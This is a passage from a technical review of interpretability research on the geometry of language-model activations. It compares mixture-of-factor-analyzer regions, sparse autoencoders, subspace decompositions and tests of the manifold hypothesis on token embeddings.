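Shafran and colleagues chose ten directions per region to balance detail against the amount of computation, so their work does not show that the regions have ten dimensions. As a check, they measured how well MFAs reconstruct 10 million new activations from Wikipedia, and compared the results with those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and k-means, which replaces each activation with its nearest centre. The table gives the mean squared error.

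| Model and layer | k-means, 1,000 centres | k-means, 8,000 | k-means, 32,000 | MFA, 32,000 | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, 18 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, 8 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

At every size, an MFA's error was 25 to 32 per cent below that of k-means with the same number of centres (leaving out layer 8 of Llama, where rounding hides the exact difference). Ten random directions out of 4,096 would remove only about 0.2 per cent of the variation, so the local directions capture far more than chance. But around 70 per cent of the variation lies outside them, so the activations in a region are stretched along a few directions but not confined to a ten-dimensional flat. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower errors in all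 settings, though in their own figures the MFA had the lower error at layer 8 of Llama and, with 32,000 regions, at layer 18 of Gemma.

The errors also give no sign of a natural number of regions. If the activations formed 5,000 compact groups of similar size, the error should fall quickly up to about 5,000 centres and slowly after that. At layer 6 of Gemma, doubling the number of k-means centres reduced the error by about 6 per cent each time between 1,000 and 8,000 centres, and by nearly 7 per cent each time between 8,000 and 32,000. The other layers whose errors are reported to enough digits show the same steady decline. We would expect this if the activations formed a continuous cloud that the algorithm cut into smaller and smaller pieces, although groups of very different sizes could also produce it.

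The choice of starting centres also matters. In one comparison, the average distance between the final centres was 144 when training started from randomly chosen activations, 108 from k-means, and 72 from random vectors. K-means gave the best fit, but such large differences suggest that the data do not determine a single map of regions.

A more direct test would project the activations from two neighbouring regions onto the line through their centres and check whether the density dips between the centres. If k-means has cut a single bell-shaped cloud in half, the density is highest at the boundary. The projection can create a false dip when the centres were computed from the same activations, so the test needs new ones.

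### Localisation and steering

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the regions matter to the model's computation. In localisation tests, researchers try to find the part of an activation that holds a particular fact. For example, they replace the part thought to hold Paris's continent with the corresponding part for Tokyo. The model should then answer "Asia" when asked for Paris's continent, without changing its other answers about Paris.

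The table shows the accuracy of five methods. The city scores are averages over continent, country and language. The multiple-choice test is about the position of the correct answer. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the main directions of all the activations together. The last two columns show supervised methods. DBM learns which coordinates to exchange, and DAS learns a suitable subspace.

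| Model and test | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, cities | 59.7 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 64.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama, cities | 61.7 | 61.7 | 70.6 | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA did better than the SAEs in every row and came close to the best supervised method on cities. But Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs for this test, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own examples, rather than using the large ones described above. They reported results for the best combination of settings. They used labels to select which parts of the MFA to exchange, as the benchmark does for SAEs.

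The city tests don't require separate regions, because a single factor analyzer with one centre and one set of directions matched the mixture's scores. In Gemma, the centres alone also did about as well as the full model. The multiple-choice test seems to support local regions more strongly, because the single analyzer reached only about 35 per cent in both models and the centres alone reached 39 per cent in Gemma. Shafran and colleagues conclude from this that locality is necessary in more complex settings. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions for all activations, scored 77.9 and 74.3 per cent. The single analyzer may have failed because it had only as many directions as one region of the mixture.

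In the steering tests, they moved an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They did this while the model continued the words "I think that", and tried 15 values of α. GPT-4o-mini then rated how well the text matched the region's theme and how fluent it was. For the SAEs, they instead added a multiple of a feature's direction. The median score for steering with centres was about twice that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. In most settings, steering with centres also beat a supervised method based on differences between averages. Telling the model in the prompt which concept to discuss worked better, as did another supervised method, ReFT-r1.

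These results show that a region's centre represents its theme in a form the model can use, which a label alone cannot show. They are not evidence that the regions are low-dimensional, because the comparison used only the centres, and they do not show that gaps separate the regions. The average of many activations from texts about films could steer a model towards films even if those activations blended smoothly into the ones for television.

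### Several subspaces inside every activation

Under another account, each activation has a component in each of several subspaces, as in the earlier example of the weather and the day of the week. Tokens can still form groups within each subspace, but a token belongs to one group for its word, another for its position and another for its topic. If each of these three properties had 20 possible values, the subspaces would need to represent only 60 values in total, while a mixture model would need 8,000 regions, one for each combination.

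Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for such subspaces without labels. They rotate the activation space, cut the rotated coordinates into blocks and measure how far each activation is from its nearest neighbour within each block. They train the rotation to make these distances small, and merge blocks that still share much information.

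To see why this works, suppose one plane holds one of ten topics, another holds one of ten positions, and we have 50 activations. If each block is one of these planes, it contains only ten different points, so nearly every activation has an exact match, meaning another activation at the same point. If each block mixes one coordinate from each plane, it can contain 100 different points, and about 60 per cent of the activations have no match. Huang and Hahn first tested the method on an artificial network with 40 features in two groups, with at most one feature active per group at a time. The network stored the groups in perpendicular subspaces of a 12-dimensional space, and the method found these subspaces almost perfectly.

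In GPT-2 small, they replaced one subspace's part of an activation with the same part from a different input and measured how much the output changed. They did this for five pieces of information whose role in the model was already known, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. If one subspace carries the information, it should account for most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect.

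Huang and Hahn's subspaces had an average coefficient of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from groups of SAE features and 0.21 for random ones. They regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. Before correction for subspace size, their subspaces scored 0.89 for the previous token but only 0.50 for the name of a sentence's subject, for which the SAE-based subspaces scored 0.74. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose its settings by performance on these tests.

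They also searched about a million activations for ones that were similar within a single subspace. At layer 4, four subspaces consistently encoded the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic.

A further experiment used larger models and prompts containing a false statement, for example that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model could complete a second sentence about the prize with "Literature", from the prompt, or "Physics", which it had learned in training. Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the prompt about 60 per cent of the time. Huang and Hahn then replaced the values in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had no stored knowledge. After this change, the model always followed the prompt. Using the same subspace to disrupt the model's access to the false statement had no such effect, but a different,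 64-dimensional subspace did affect the model's use of the prompt.

The method always divides the whole space into perpendicular subspaces, so finding such a division is not evidence that the division is natural. The replacement experiments are better evidence, but some of the small subspaces had no clear meaning. The method also started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, which may be too coarse for simple properties.

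*Transformers learn factored representations* tests the same account on data whose structure is known. The researchers built sequences from five hidden processes that run in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations is a single token. A small transformer received only these tokens, with no information about the symbols combined in each one.

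To predict the next token well, the transformer must track what earlier tokens indicate about each process. This takes three numbers per process, but they add up to a fixed total, so two dimensions are enough. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 10 dimensions. Tracking every joint state would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242, of which 135 would hold 95 per cent of the variance. In the trained 120-dimensional model, 11 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variance. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions needed for each process added up to 14. The combined data needed 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly.

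They then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate tracking was no longer optimal. At every noise level, the model's activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, which recovered the lost accuracy. This suggests that transformers are biased toward separate subspaces, at least in small models whose data come from a few nearly independent processes. Natural text has no known list of such processes.

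An experiment could help decide between this account and separate regions by combining the topic part of one activation with the position part of another and checking whether the result resembles real activations. Most combinations should resemble them if the subspaces coexist, but many should fall between the regions if tokens belong to distinct ones.

### Vocabulary embeddings are a different set of points

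Some evidence about low-dimensional structure concerns the input (or vocabulary) embeddings. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them, one per vocabulary token, and they are the same in every text. Contextual activations differ with each occurrence of a token, so their number has no limit.

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) test whether the vocabulary embeddings lie on a smooth manifold. For each token, they count how many others lie within a distance r. Doubling r multiplies the count by four on a flat sheet and by eight in a solid block, so the slope of log count against log r estimates the dimension.

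On a manifold without sharp bends, the slope should stay the same as r grows. Robinson and colleagues also test a looser model, which they call a fibre bundle, where the slope can fall. A ribbon, for instance, looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional further away. If the slope rises, the data fit neither model.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, small r | Fibre bundle rejected, large r |
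|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand contradicts the manifold model. One exception is enough in principle, but testing many tokens can produce exceptions by chance. Robinson and colleagues use a threshold of 0.001, at which 50,257 tests would produce about 50 rejections by chance alone. They report that their p-values account for multiple testing, but if the counts do not, most of the listed tokens could be false alarms. The smallest p-value in each model, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, is stronger evidence because it is at most about 1 per cent even when multiplied by the number of tokens.

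A rejection can mean that the surface has a sharp point or a pinch, or that it is smooth but very strongly curved. The estimated dimension also differs greatly between tokens. At small distances in Mistral-7B, it was below 9 for a quarter of the tokens and above 220 for another quarter.

Such differences suggest a stratified space, which joins pieces (strata) of different dimensions, like a sheet of paper with a thread attached. Robinson and colleagues stress that ruling out a manifold does not establish any particular alternative. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) explores the stratified alternative for language model embeddings. It combines several dictionaries of directions, each with its own level of sparsity, and trains a network to choose among them for each input. The number of directions can therefore differ between regions, whereas Shafran and colleagues fix it at ten. But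 a network that has to choose among dictionaries will divide any data into parts, so the division alone doesn't prove that the strata exist.

Robinson and colleagues prove, without measuring activations, that under certain conditions irregularities in the vocabulary's embeddings carry over to the output of a "generic" transformer, meaning one without exceptional weights. With the small-distance estimates, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet the conditions, but GPT-2 and Llemma-7B do not. The theorem does not imply that activations in the middle of a network form regions, and the counts in the table are not evidence about those activations.

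### What do the regions mean, and does attention create them?

Word identity is the simplest explanation for many regions. The narrow ones centre on a single token, and the embedding layer already gives every occurrence of a token the same vector. The broad regions must reflect something else, most likely topic. Position is harder to assess because Shafran and colleagues' labels distinguish meaning from syntax, and a reader who sees only short extracts would hardly notice that they all come from the same place in their texts. Huang and Hahn found a subspace for position in GPT-2, so some regions may partly reflect position.

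None of these studies isolates attention as the cause, since the feed-forward networks also write to the residual stream. Attention must have helped produce the subspaces that hold the previous token or the topic, because only attention passes information between tokens. But the clustering theorems describe attention pulling tokens together, which is different from carrying information into a subspace.

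In the experiments with five hidden processes, much of the structure appeared before the first attention layer. The trained embeddings had about 12 important dimensions, just enough to represent the symbols of each process separately. Recurrent networks, which have no attention, also learned partly separate representations from the same data. The structure of the data and the prediction task may therefore explain much of the geometry, whatever the architecture.

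A direct test would be to fit regions to the residual stream just before an attention layer and measure whether the layer moves new activations closer to the low-dimensional flats of their regions. Repeating the measurement around the feed-forward network would show whether attention or the feed-forward network moves them closer by a larger amount.
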